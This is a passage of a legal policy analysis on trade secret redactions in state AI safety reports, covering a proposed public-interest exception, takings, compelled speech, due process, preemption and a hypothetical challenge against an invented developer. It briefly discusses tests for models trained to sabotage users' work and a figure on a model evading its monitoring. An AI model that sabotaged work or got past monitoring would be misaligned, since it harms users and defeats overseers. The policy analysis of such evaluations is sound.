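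He argues that the burden on developers would be light. Unless somebody contests a redaction, the clause has an effect only if the developer itself concludes that the secret is indispensable to informing the public, that it can't convey the point another way, and that no other ground for redaction applies. The clause's main weakness is that a developer that would rather not publish can avoid doing so by deciding any one of these questions in its own favor, so the exception also needs a challenge procedure.

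Hattingh still considers the exception more important than the procedure because of how it would affect later laws. A company can argue that a law forcing it to reveal a secret takes its property, and the argument is stronger if the company reasonably expected secrecy when it invested. Laws that protect every AI trade secret encourage that expectation. Enacting an exception early would warn developers not to expect secrecy. Hattingh finds it ironic that the bills lack this exception, since the report that motivated one of them had cited the tobacco industry's lack of transparency as a failure not to repeat.

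Some of the early opportunity has gone, because the three legislatures enacted their laws without an exception and developers have been working under California's since January 2026. Someone who mainly wants better reports next year should probably put the procedure first. Hattingh's ranking makes more sense for a state that wants to stay free to demand more in five years.

### Models in existing law

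*Oil and gas* (2013), a California act regulating well stimulation, which includes fracking and similar treatments with acid, added section 3160 to the state's Public Resources Code. As enacted, the section lists five things that are never trade secrets: the names of the chemicals in an additive, the concentrations of the additives in the fluid, pollution monitoring data, health and safety data about the fluids, and the composition of the fluid that comes back up the well. The regulator therefore doesn't have to decide whether the public needs a particular chemical's name. This rule explains the very low rate of withholding in California's FracFocus forms.

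Suppliers can still keep some trade secrets, but to claim one they must give the regulator the full information and offer "substitute information" for the public, which is a list of the additive's ingredients in any order. The regulator must approve the list. People who live near the well can then look up every chemical, without the list revealing to competitors the proportions in which the supplier mixes them.

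The list works because most of its items are easy to recognize, but "health and safety data" is vague, and the act doesn't define it. If an AI law borrowed the phrase, a developer would argue that it covered only the results of a safety test, and the attorney general would argue that it also covered the method.

A rule for storage tanks in the Pennsylvania Code's *Administration of the Storage Tank and Spill Prevention Program* (1991) goes much further. A company that wants the state's environmental department to keep information confidential must show that the information is a trade secret or other confidential business information, and that it is not "emission, discharge or testing data" or anything else that relates to public health, safety, welfare or the environment. This leaves a company applying for a fuel tank permit some room to protect its business, but almost every sentence in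 a document about catastrophic risk relates to public safety, so the same wording there would nearly abolish the trade secret ground. The Pennsylvania Code uses nearly the same wording for one of its waste programs.

The tank rule has a narrower provision that suits AI better. The department may disclose information from a permit application if it decides that people need it to make informed comments on the application. This ties disclosure to a decision that people are about to make. The AI laws have no comment period, so a legislature would have to specify which decisions the information should inform, such as whether to use a model or ask for stricter laws.

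Pennsylvania leaves more to the regulator in its radiation program. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Availability of records*, the department can release a trade secret if it determines that disclosure is in the public interest and necessary for the department to do its job. A cautious department could choose never to make that determination.

Section 1060 (1965) of the California Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, unless the refusal would tend to "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". The section is a rule of evidence, but section 3160 applies it to public disclosure of fracking secrets, so a legislature can adopt the same limit in an AI law by citing it. The fraud half would help if a published summary said that a model had passed its sabotage tests but the redacted paragraph recorded a failure. The injustice half gives less guidance because the readers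 of a safety report aren't parties to a lawsuit, whereas the court in Bridgestone/Firestone, the tire case, could consider what was fair to the family that was suing.

A companion rule for criminal trials is clearer about weighing the public's interest against the secret. According to FindLaw's copy, a judge may close part of a trial to protect a trade secret only if disclosure would probably seriously harm the owner and no "overriding public interest" favors keeping the proceeding open.

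The last model is a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists it as still in committee. The bill would protect developers from lawsuits over an AI product's errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use the product in their work. In return, a developer would have to publish a model card (a technical description of the product) and its model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the model's behavior. The developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets "unrelated to the safety" of the product, and would have to justify each redaction in writing at the time. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis's office says the purpose is to let professionals make informed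 decisions about the tools they use.

This wording is stricter than Hattingh's because it bars developers from redacting any passage that relates to safety, even if nobody needs to read it. The bill also allows no redactions on public safety grounds, which would be dangerous in a law about catastrophic risk. A developer couldn't redact an instruction that specified which steps in making a nerve agent the model should refuse to explain.

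VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* points out that a company could keep its specification secret under the bill if it accepted liability. The article also reports a worry that companies would redact too much in the name of intellectual property. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a research group, suggests making companies explain how each redaction serves the public interest. They would find it hard to justify redacting a purely commercial secret on those grounds.

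### A threshold, a test method and model weights

The wording matters most for secrets that are both valuable and relevant to safety. If a state applied each formula to an AI developer's secrets, the results would probably look like this:

| | Score that triggers safeguards | Easily copied test method | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hattingh's clause | Usually published, at least in substance | Open to dispute | Secret |
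| A list like section 3160's, naming thresholds and results | Published | Secret | Secret |
| Pennsylvania's "relates to" public safety | Published | Published | Arguably published |
| Section 1060's fraud or injustice | Secret, unless it exposes a false statement | Secret, unless it exposes a false statement | Secret |
| RISE Act's "unrelated to the safety" | Published | Published | Arguably published |

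Suppose a developer will add safeguards against cyberattacks once a model scores 60 on an in-house test, and its new model scores 52. If the developer redacts the threshold, readers can't tell whether 52 is far below it or close to it. No one outside the company could notice if it raised the threshold to 70 before testing its next model, either. There is therefore a strong case that the public needs to know the threshold.

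A reasonable reviewer could doubt that the public needs the threshold score. If nobody outside the company has seen the test, people can't interpret a score of 60 unless they know what a model scoring 60 can do. The developer could offer a substitute disclosure, a rewritten passage that tells the public what matters for safety and leaves the secret out. It might say that a model at the threshold can break into a typical small company's network without human help, that the new model reached about 87% of the threshold score, and that the threshold hasn't changed since the last report. The developer would also have to withhold the new model's raw score, because a rival could use it and the percentage to calculate the threshold. Another reviewer might insist on both numbers, because a company can describe the same ability in reassuring or alarming words. That reviewer would be right if the developer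 has a record of moving its thresholds.

Hattingh's example of a test method that rivals could copy just by knowing its basic premise is the hardest of these cases, because even a short description would destroy the secret.

The company might solve this by publishing evidence that the test works. Suppose it runs the test on 20 models it has trained to sabotage their users' work and 20 similar models without that training, and the test flags 17 of the first group and 2 of the second. Readers would learn that the test missed 15% of the sabotaging models and raised a false alarm on 10% of the harmless ones, but rivals would still not know how the test works.

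One reviewer might accept publishing the figures without the method, because the public mainly needs to know how often the test fails. Another would object that deliberately trained sabotage may be easier to detect than sabotage that arises by accident, and that only someone who knows the method can tell whether that was true of this test. The state could settle this by having an outside evaluator read the method, check the figures and publish an opinion on whether the trial was realistic. If the evaluator concluded that the figures were misleading without the method, the developer would have to publish the method.

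Model weights are an easier case because publishing them would give everyone the model itself, including people who want to strip out its safeguards. Hattingh acknowledges that judging a model's risks can require "deep access" to material like its weights. Reviewers might disagree about whether outside researchers should be able to study the weights under supervision and publish their findings, but that wouldn't require releasing the weights. The AI laws don't require weights in any public document, and if they did, the cybersecurity ground for redaction would protect them. An express exemption for weights therefore wouldn't reduce what the public learns, and it would stop opponents from using weights as an argument against the whole clause.

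Much of the disagreement about thresholds and methods comes from the words "reasonably inform the public", because ordinary users and specialists need different information. A legislature could tell reviewers to consider what a reasonable outside safety researcher would need, since Anthropic's definition of a "significantly redacted" report already uses that reader.

A state could also adopt the procedure for substitutes from section 3160. A developer that had proved its information was a trade secret would propose a substitute, and the reviewing body would decide whether a researcher would reach the same view of the risk from the substitute as from the original. If the developer refused to propose a substitute, or kept offering uninformative ones, it would have to publish the original. This would give the developer a good reason to write an informative substitute.

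### What publication could cost

The exception may discourage companies from developing safety methods that are worth the cost only if rivals don't have them. Suppose a safety test would cost $4 million to develop, save the company $3 million in its own work, and be worth another $2 million if kept from rivals. The company would develop the test if it could keep it secret, because the $5 million benefit exceeds the cost. If it expected to have to publish the method, the benefit would fall to $3 million and it would drop the project. A test that saved the company $5 million in its own work would go ahead either way.

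Hattingh's article doesn't estimate how many methods are like that, and California's fracking rule is only weak evidence. Operators kept filing forms after the state made them name almost every ingredient, so the rule didn't drive every supplier away, but the forms can't show whether suppliers kept their newest products out of the state. The better reply is that a good substitute disclosure lets the company keep the method secret, so the loss of incentive is limited to cases where no substitute would do. When a rival copies a published safety test, its models may also become safer, a public benefit that the company's own accounts leave out.

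A more serious risk is that developers would write vaguer documents, which could leave the public with less information than it gets now. Developers already have a reason to leave out sensitive details, and the exception would strengthen it, because even a valid trade secret claim might no longer keep those details from being published.

Section 3160 avoids this because the act also specifies what companies must report, down to the name and maximum concentration of each chemical. Leaving out an ingredient therefore breaks the law just as withholding one does. An AI exception should likewise be part of a duty to disclose. A legislature could require a large developer's report to contain whatever a reasonable outside safety researcher would need to judge the model's catastrophic risk, and bar the developer from leaving any of it out as a trade secret unless an approved substitute serves the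 same purpose. It could also require every report to cover test results and capability thresholds. A company could still write its report badly on purpose, but the state could then sue over the omission.

Foreign competitors would also read the published passages, and those the state can't regulate could study every report and disclose nothing in return. This objection to publication is strongest for test questions and tasks. A rival can make its own model better at hacking by training it on a difficult set of published hacking tasks. Other developers can also train on them, by accident or on purpose, until the test no longer measures much.

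That is a good reason to keep the tasks themselves out of the exception and publish a description, a few retired examples and the results. Developers could also still redact on national security grounds where publication would harm more than an American company's sales. Many developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before any state required it, despite foreign competition. This suggests that publishing descriptions at that level of detail does them little commercial harm, though the passages they left out may well be more valuable. If a foreign developer copies a better test for bioweapons risk, that may also protect people in the United States, since a pandemic would cross borders.

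### Disclosure to the state alone

As a compromise, developers could offer to show the state everything and keep only their trade secrets from the public. This has several advantages. The state could hire people to evaluate a sabotage test, which few members of the public could do. Confidential review also catches mistakes. METR found a false claim about Anthropic's staff survey only because it could question the company in private. Companies may also give fuller answers if they know those answers will stay confidential.

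Section 3160 shows how far confidential disclosure can reach beyond a single agency. It requires the oil regulator to set up a procedure for sharing trade secrets with other public officials who need them for their work, with contractors, and with doctors in an emergency or treating a patient. A toxicologist or epidemiologist working in public health can also get them, by explaining in writing why the research requires that specific chemical and its concentration. A doctor may pass the information on to the patient. An AI law could similarly give the results of a cyberattack evaluation to the people who defend hospitals and power grids. (The fracking law doesn't require recipients to sign confidentiality agreements. An AI law should, because an outside researcher might later work for a rival.)

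But confidential disclosure can substitute for publication only if the officials who receive the information can act on it. California's oil regulator can, because an operator needs a permit before it fracks a well, and the regulator must evaluate the risk before deciding whether to grant one. None of the three AI laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. An official who read an alarming test result in confidence could check whether the company had followed the law, and sue if it hadn't, but these laws give the official no power to stop the release of a dangerous model that its developer had described honestly.

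The AI laws rely instead on other people reading the reports. Hattingh says public frameworks are meant to let outsiders study them and hold developers to them, as a first step toward common standards. A hospital in Ohio deciding whether to use a model can't draw on a report that only California officials can read. Legislators deciding whether the state needs the power to block model releases would also lack the evidence, unless the officials holding it could share it. METR itself has acknowledged that even an expert reviewer with private access is a limited replacement for public disclosure.

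The case for confidential disclosure would be much stronger if a state required approval before release. Until then, the state should receive the full text, and the public should get at least a substitute good enough for an outside researcher to judge the risk. Confidentiality would then cover what the substitute leaves out, such as the exact score, the test questions and the working details of the method.

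## Constitutional and federal limits on a state's challenge

When a state rejects a trade secret claim and publishes the redacted passage, the developer can argue that the state took its property, forced it to speak, or denied it a fair hearing. It can also argue that federal law overrides state law. The property argument depends mainly on whether the passage was a trade secret.

### False claims and true secrets

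The Fifth Amendment, which applies to the states through the Fourteenth, forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A trade secret is property only to the extent that state law recognizes it as a trade secret. If a developer redacts a test result that its employees have already presented at a conference, the result is no longer secret, and a state that publishes it takes no property. Likewise, if a redaction covers a secret number and surrounding sentences that are not secret, a state can restore the sentences without taking property, as long as it leaves the number redacted.

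Publishing a genuine trade secret destroys it, because anyone can then use the information. A challenge procedure under the current AI laws would publish one only by mistake, but a public-interest exception would do so by design. Takings law is therefore a serious obstacle to the exception and a fairly minor one to the right to contest redactions.

It still matters for a challenge because the reviewing body can make mistakes. If it wrongly decides that a scoring method was common knowledge, the state will publish a real secret, believing that the developer's claim of secrecy was false.

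### Monsanto's three periods

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the federal government before selling them across state lines, and its applications contained formulas and data on health, safety and the environment. The U.S. Supreme Court considered whether EPA would take Monsanto's property by disclosing the data, and held that the answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted them.

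The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Oregon and other western states, analyzes the case period by period in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). The table's last column adds the nearest AI equivalent.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | Rule on disclosure at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
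| Before 1972 | None | No | A secret from before any AI safety law |
| 1972 to 1978 | EPA could not disclose data marked as a trade secret | Yes | Arguably, a passage redacted under today's clause |
| After 1978 | EPA could disclose health, safety and environmental data, even if secret | No | A report published after a public-interest exception takes effect |

In the first period, Monsanto had no promise of secrecy and worked in an industry that had long attracted public concern and regulation, so it should have realized that the government might one day publish safety data. In the second, Monsanto had an explicit statutory promise of secrecy, and breaking it could be a taking. In the third, Monsanto knew the conditions and submitted its data anyway to get a registration. The Court added that a company that valued its secrets more than American sales could sell its pesticide only abroad.

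In Monsanto's case, the Court decided the question solely on the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, one factor in the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Courts use this test when a regulation reduces the value of property without physically seizing it. The other factors are the regulation's economic impact and the character of the government's action.

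Lower courts have sometimes found such an expectation without any explicit promise. Hattingh gives the example of *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish a tobacco product's ingredients if this "could reduce risks to public health". Nobody had promised the companies secrecy, but American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret, and the court thought they could reasonably rely on that.

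Three years later, the same court heard a challenge to a state law that required pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen in drug insurance, to disclose conflicts of interest and financial information to their clients. The controlling opinion, *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe*, concluded that companies in such a heavily regulated industry should have expected that they might have to disclose information. *Philip Morris* is therefore most useful to a company that can show a long history of little regulation.

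### The expectation that redaction clauses create

These cases are the basis for Hattingh's worry that today's redaction clauses encourage developers to expect secrecy. The worry is well founded for secrets that developers create while the clauses are in force. Suppose a company spends $10 million in 2026 on a new sabotage test and redacts the method under California's clause, and in 2029 California requires it to publish the method. The company will compare its position to Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978.

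The comparison is inexact because Monsanto had given its data to an agency that the statute barred from disclosing it, whereas California's clause only excuses a developer from publishing certain passages, which the developer keeps. That is not obviously a promise never to require their publication. If it isn't one, the developer's position is closer to Monsanto's before 1972, when there was no express promise and the government might well act once it focused on the issue.

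It is also uncertain which date's law would apply. The Supreme Court looked at the law in force when Monsanto submitted its data. If courts do the same for AI, a 2029 exception could apply to every report published after it took effect, including reports that describe older methods. But Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, and Hattingh both look to the law in force when the company developed the information. That reading would protect the 2026 method for as long as it stayed secret and useful.

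A legislature could reduce the risk by announcing an exception a year or two before it takes effect and applying it only to new models. Developers could then decide whether to keep using an old secret method or replace it. AI secrets lose value quickly, so the expectations that today's clauses create should fade much faster than the tobacco industry's did.

In a later article on xAI's lawsuit, Hattingh himself gives reasons to doubt that developers can expect complete secrecy. American law has long balanced commercial secrets against the public's interest in information, and California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. AI regulation was also still new when companies such as xAI invested, so they had little reason to assume that none would follow. These points apply to the safety laws too. The current redaction clauses probably make a later exception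 harder, but not impossible, to defend. Adding a sentence to the current laws that reserves the right to require more disclosure would remove much of the problem.

### Oregon's drug-price law

Oregon has a law like the one Hattingh wants, but it covers drug prices. Since 2018, manufacturers have had to file a report on any drug that costs at least $100 for a month's supply or a shorter course of treatment and whose price rose by 10% or more over the previous year. The report covers the manufacturer's costs, revenue and profit on the drug, and the factors behind the increase. The state's Department of Consumer and Business Services must post it online.

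A manufacturer can mark information as a trade secret, but the department can still publish it if it isn't a trade secret under Oregon's public records law or if the public interest requires disclosure. Otherwise, the department must withhold it. The statute doesn't define when the public interest requires disclosure.

By May 2020, manufacturers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports. By December 2023 the total had passed 10,500, according to their trade association, Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA). The department had not published any item that a company claimed as secret. When the trial judge asked whether the lawsuit had influenced this, the state's lawyer said it was possible. An AI agency with the same power might be just as reluctant to use it while a constitutional challenge was pending. The challenge to Oregon's law has been pending since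 December 2019.

PhRMA won in the trial court in 2024 on both its property and speech claims, but the Ninth Circuit reversed both rulings in August 2025. Judge Lucy Koh wrote the opinion, and Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part.

On property, the court accepted that Oregon law treats trade secrets as property but rejected PhRMA's argument that publishing one is automatically a taking. It applied the Penn Central test and found that none of the three factors supported PhRMA:

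- The law openly warned manufacturers that the state might publish their secrets, as the post-1978 statute had warned Monsanto. Drug companies had worked under close regulation since at least 1906, and Oregon's trade secret law had contained a public-interest exception since 1987.
- Publication might not destroy a secret's whole value. If the secret is a compilation of data, for example, the state could publish only part of it.
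- The state would be adjusting economic burdens for the common good, which courts treat more leniently than a physical invasion of property.

PhRMA challenged the exception on its face, before the state had ever used it, so it had to show that every use would be unlawful, and it couldn't. The court left open whether particular uses would be unlawful. A company whose secret the state actually publishes can still sue, and it might win if the secret was a single valuable fact that the public had little need to know.

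All three judges agreed on this result. Bea relied on Oregon's longstanding public-interest exception, which he thought made it unreasonable to expect absolute protection. This is good evidence for Hattingh's advice to legislate early, because Oregon enacted the exception in 1987 and it helped to defend a different law almost forty years later.

AI developers could argue that their case is different because their industry hasn't been regulated for a century and because they need no license to release a model, whereas Monsanto got a registration in return for its data. PhRMA made a version of the second argument, citing *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell 53% of a raisin crop as a fair exchange for surrendering the other 47%. The Ninth Circuit replied that entry to a highly regulated market is a valuable benefit,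 and that the Supreme Court in *Horne* had distinguished laws that require companies to disclose health and safety information in order to sell hazardous substances.

That last point should help a state that wants to publish facts about catastrophic risk. But the exchange argument works only if a company can avoid disclosure by staying out of the state's market. The AI laws define a frontier developer by computing power and revenue, without reference to sales in the state, so a legislature that adds a public-interest exception should expressly tie it to offering the model in the state.

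A state could also publish a true secret and pay for it, since the Constitution forbids only taking without compensation. Hattingh notes that a taking doesn't necessarily invalidate a law if owners have a way to seek payment. However, a method that saves a leading developer months of work could be worth a very large sum, and the state couldn't reduce what it owed by withdrawing the passage once rivals had read it. That risk would give officials a strong reason to accept a substitute disclosure.

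The Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in October 2025, and PhRMA took it to the Supreme Court, where it is called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026), PhRMA asks whether companies in highly regulated industries "categorically lack" reasonable expectations about their secrets. PhRMA's question overstates the ruling, in which the Ninth Circuit noted that expectations vary with the secret and the public interest involved.

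On June 22, 2026, the Court asked the federal government for its views. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, explains that the Court does this in only about a dozen cases a term and that the request suggests the justices are considering whether to take the case. Morgan compares the effect of Oregon's law to corporate espionage and works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes the law. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026) shows that the AI developer xAI had already filed a brief in March.

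### xAI's suit against California

xAI has its own case in the Ninth Circuit. On December 29, 2025, three days before California's AB 2013 took effect, the company sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing it. The complaint calls this law on training-data summaries a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

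The company says that the law takes its property, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow. Its first property theory is that California is appropriating its trade secrets outright. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won on this theory, which courts developed for land and physical goods. The second is that the law interferes with the secrets so severely that it amounts to a taking under Penn Central. This argument is more conventional, and other companies have won with it.

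xAI's best fact is that AB 2013 reaches back to models released since January 2022, more than two years before California enacted it. A company can't decide to stay out of a market that it entered years ago. The safety laws avoid this problem as long as they apply only to new reports, and a state that creates a challenge procedure should think twice before ordering developers to restore passages in old ones on public-interest grounds. (Old redactions that were never valid are a different matter, since removing them takes nothing.)

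On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The judge also criticized xAI for describing its secrets too abstractly. Any developer will have trouble avoiding this, because to prove that publication would take its property, it has to identify that property, which it can't safely do in a public complaint. A challenge procedure with sealed filings would remove that excuse for vagueness and give a court a specific passage to rule on.

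The ruling is an early one about a law that requires only summaries, so it doesn't establish that a state may publish a specific secret. xAI appealed and, in its May 2026 opening brief, called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California answered on July 15. A week later, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups filed a brief supporting California.

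Hattingh expects the safety laws to survive this kind of legal challenge more easily than AB 2013, because they concern mass deaths and billion-dollar damage and because they exempt trade secrets. A public-interest exception would give up the advantage of exempting trade secrets, so the laws' defense would rest entirely on the severity of the harms.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply one of three tests to a disclosure law:

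| Test | When it usually applies | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law compels a political or ideological message, or other speech that isn't commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | The speech is commercial | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary |
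| The *Zauderer* test (1985) | The speech is commercial, and the information is purely factual and uncontroversial | The requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest |

The level of scrutiny a court applies often decides the case. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to two California internet laws because it thought they made companies give opinions on contested political subjects. One law required online businesses to assess whether their services could harm children. The other required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

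The court treated Oregon's drug reports as commercial speech, because they gave buyers economic facts about particular products on the market. It didn't decide which of the two lower tests applied, because the law passed the stricter one. Oregon wanted to correct an imbalance of information between drug companies and buyers, and publishing facts about prices and costs directly served that aim. Bea would have struck down the parts that make a company explain its pricing strategy, because he considered that explanation noncommercial speech.

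An AI safety report contains both facts about a product, such as a model's score on a cyberattack test, and judgments on disputed subjects, such as a conclusion that the model poses little risk of catastrophe. A developer could compare such a judgment to the opinions about harm to children. A reviewing body would therefore have a stronger legal basis for ordering a developer to publish scores, thresholds and test conditions than for ordering it to publish a redacted discussion of what they mean for society.

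Reports on a specific model also fit the Oregon decision better than frameworks do. A framework is less closely connected to any commercial transaction because it describes how the whole company manages risk, including risk from models it uses only internally.

Even under intermediate scrutiny, a developer could argue that requiring publication is more extensive than necessary because the developer could show the redacted passage to the state in confidence. PhRMA didn't propose any narrower disclosure, so the Ninth Circuit never had to consider one. The state's best reply is that confidential disclosure can't replace publication while officials can't stop a dangerous release. The state should also be ready to name the people who would use the information, such as hospitals choosing a model, because satisfying consumers' curiosity is generally not a substantial interest.

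The First Amendment risk may also depend on who publishes the passage. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring professional fundraisers to tell potential donors how much of the money they raised had gone to charity. The Court suggested that the state could collect and publish the figures itself. Koh relied on this when she upheld Oregon's law, under which the state publishes the information. The AI laws require developers to post their reports on their own websites. A state that wins a challenge could reduce that risk by posting the restored passage on a government page, with a note that the developer had redacted it. The developer could still publish its own explanation elsewhere.

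For the same reason, the state shouldn't write a substitute disclosure and make the developer publish it as the developer's own words. The state can reject a draft as uninformative and explain what is missing, but the developer should write the revision.

Requiring developers to justify their redactions carries less risk, because they explain themselves only to the state. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to a federal rule on reporting its holdings. To keep the holdings confidential, the manager might have had to describe its investment strategy and explain why disclosure would be harmful. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected the argument that this was compelled speech and applied a lenient test. A developer who had to explain to an attorney general why a score was a trade secret would be in nearly the same position.

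A speech claim could defeat the duty to publish a report at all, whereas a takings claim protects only true secrets. Sokhansanj points out that xAI wants courts to limit the Zauderer test to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a commercial transaction. That would put many of the transparency duties in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in doubt, along with similar rules in finance and public health. In Oregon's case, PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether an interest in correcting "information asymmetries" about a product is enough to justify a reporting law. A broad ruling against Oregon would force states to defend their AI laws mainly as protection against physical catastrophe, an interest Oregon's drug law did not serve.

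### Notice, a hearing and a stay

The Fourteenth Amendment also forbids a state to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. A developer is therefore entitled to a fair process for deciding whether a redacted passage is its property, even if the redaction turns out to be baseless and the developer had no property in the passage.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that courts should decide how much procedure due process requires by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Court found this acceptable, partly because he could have a hearing later and receive the benefits he had missed if he won.

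A developer can't get its secret back once it is published, so its hearing has to come before publication. Hattingh thinks that clear standards, notice and an opportunity to be heard would deal with most due process concerns. The notice should identify each disputed passage and the reason the state doubts the claim, and give the developer enough time to collect evidence. Thirty days, the period EPA allows companies to support a challenged claim about a chemical's name, seems reasonable.

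The hearing needn't resemble a trial, because most disputes would depend on documents, such as access logs and published papers, that the reviewing body can read without hearing witnesses. If the result depends on whether an engineer is telling the truth about what rivals know, the developer should be able to call that engineer to testify and to question the state's expert. The reviewing body should give written reasons so that a court can check them.

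An attorney general who investigates a company, rules on its redaction claim and then sues it for penalties is open to an accusation of bias. Courts often let one agency both investigate and decide, but a state could avoid the dispute by giving the decision to officials who don't work on the penalty suit, or by having a court decide the claim anew.

The most important safeguard is a stay that keeps the passage sealed long enough for the developer to go to court. EPA's rules on toxic substances usually allow 30 days between the decision and disclosure. A state could end the stay automatically if the developer doesn't go to court in time, since the developer would have had its opportunity to do so. If the developer does meet the deadline, the state could allow the judge to extend the stay only if the developer has a reasonable chance of winning.

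Default release is riskier if a company that sued on time can still lose its secret because the court is slow, as under California's refinery law. A developer in that position would have a respectable due process argument. The state could prevent this by letting the court briefly block release when it needs more time.

A public-interest exception especially needs clear standards. xAI already argues that "high-level summary" is too vague, and developers would surely say the same of a duty to publish whatever is necessary to "reasonably inform the public". Their complaint would be weaker if penalties applied only after the reviewing body had told them which passage to publish.

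### Federal preemption

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. The obvious federal law to raise against a state's challenge is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court when someone misappropriates it. PhRMA argued that the act preempted Oregon's law, but the trial court ruled for Oregon on that point in 2024, and the appeal didn't concern it.

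The act is a poor basis for stopping a state because it exempts otherwise lawful activity by state governments and leaves other trade secret remedies in place. Hattingh likewise concludes that the most relevant federal legislation doesn't preempt state trade secret law. A developer could still argue that a particular publication was unlawful for another reason, such as being a taking, but the case would then depend on that reason rather than on the act.

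PhRMA also claimed that Oregon's law interfered with interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. The trial court declined to rule for either side without a fuller record. AI developers will probably make the same claim, because a passage that California publishes is no longer secret anywhere in the country. But that is true of anything a state publishes, including the court records and permit files that states have long released.

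The federal government has taken a more hostile stance toward state AI laws. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, President Trump directed the U.S. attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considers onerous, including any that compel developers to disclose information in a way that would violate the First Amendment. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws on that list, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI that would preempt conflicting state laws.

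A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The task force needs a legal basis to sue, and where no federal statute conflicts with the state's law, it would have to rely on constitutional arguments similar to those xAI and PhRMA are making. The communications commission could preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it, and its authority over telecommunications probably doesn't cover AI developers' safety reports. The order may affect a state's willingness to act more than its legal power to do so, since a governor might not want to risk federal money over one redacted paragraph.

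The Supreme Court has asked the administration to advise it on whether to hear the Oregon case, a First Amendment challenge to a state disclosure law. That request is more significant because the administration itself wants to challenge state AI disclosure laws on First Amendment grounds.

Congress could settle by statute whether states may contest redactions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but a narrower law could attract more support. If Congress barred states from requiring safety reports, they would have no redactions left to contest. If it created a federal reporting duty and allowed states to retain their own, a state could probably continue testing trade secret claims in the documents it required, though it could not publish anything that the federal law kept confidential. States that want to keep this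 power would do better to ask Congress to protect it expressly than to leave courts to decide whether the law's silence about redactions was deliberate.

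## One challenge followed from filing to publication

Suppose California has amended SB 53 to add a right to contest redactions. A review unit of two lawyers and an engineer in the attorney general's office decides the disputes, and none of them takes part in suing developers for penalties. A developer has to produce evidence for each redaction and convince the unit that it is more likely than not necessary. The law has no public-interest exception, so a valid trade secret can stay secret.

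Larkfield, an invented company large enough for the law to cover it fully, releases a new model. On the same day it publishes a transparency report and a revised frontier AI framework, with three passages missing:

| Missing passage | Document | Ground claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Two paragraphs on how the company tests whether a model could help make a biological weapon | Framework | Trade secret |
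| One figure, showing how often the new model got past the monitoring on it in a test | Transparency report | Trade secret |
| One page on how the company guards its model weights | Framework | Cybersecurity |

### Filing, screening and notice

On the day of release, Larkfield files a public index of the redactions, a signed page of reasons for each one, and sealed copies of the test method and the figure. It keeps the security page on its own premises and files a cryptographic hash of it, so the state can check later that nobody has altered the text.

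The unit has ten days to screen the claims by asking whether each would succeed if everything in it were true. Larkfield says it withheld the security page because "disclosure would harm our security", but doesn't explain who could use the information or how. That claim fails, and Larkfield gets one chance to correct it. The two trade secret claims pass because Larkfield has asserted all the necessary facts.

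Anyone can comment on the index during those ten days. On day 6, a graduate student comments that one of Larkfield's engineers described the missing figure at a security conference two months earlier, and that a recording is online. Larkfield should have listed the talk in its reasons, but perhaps the lawyer who wrote them didn't know about it.

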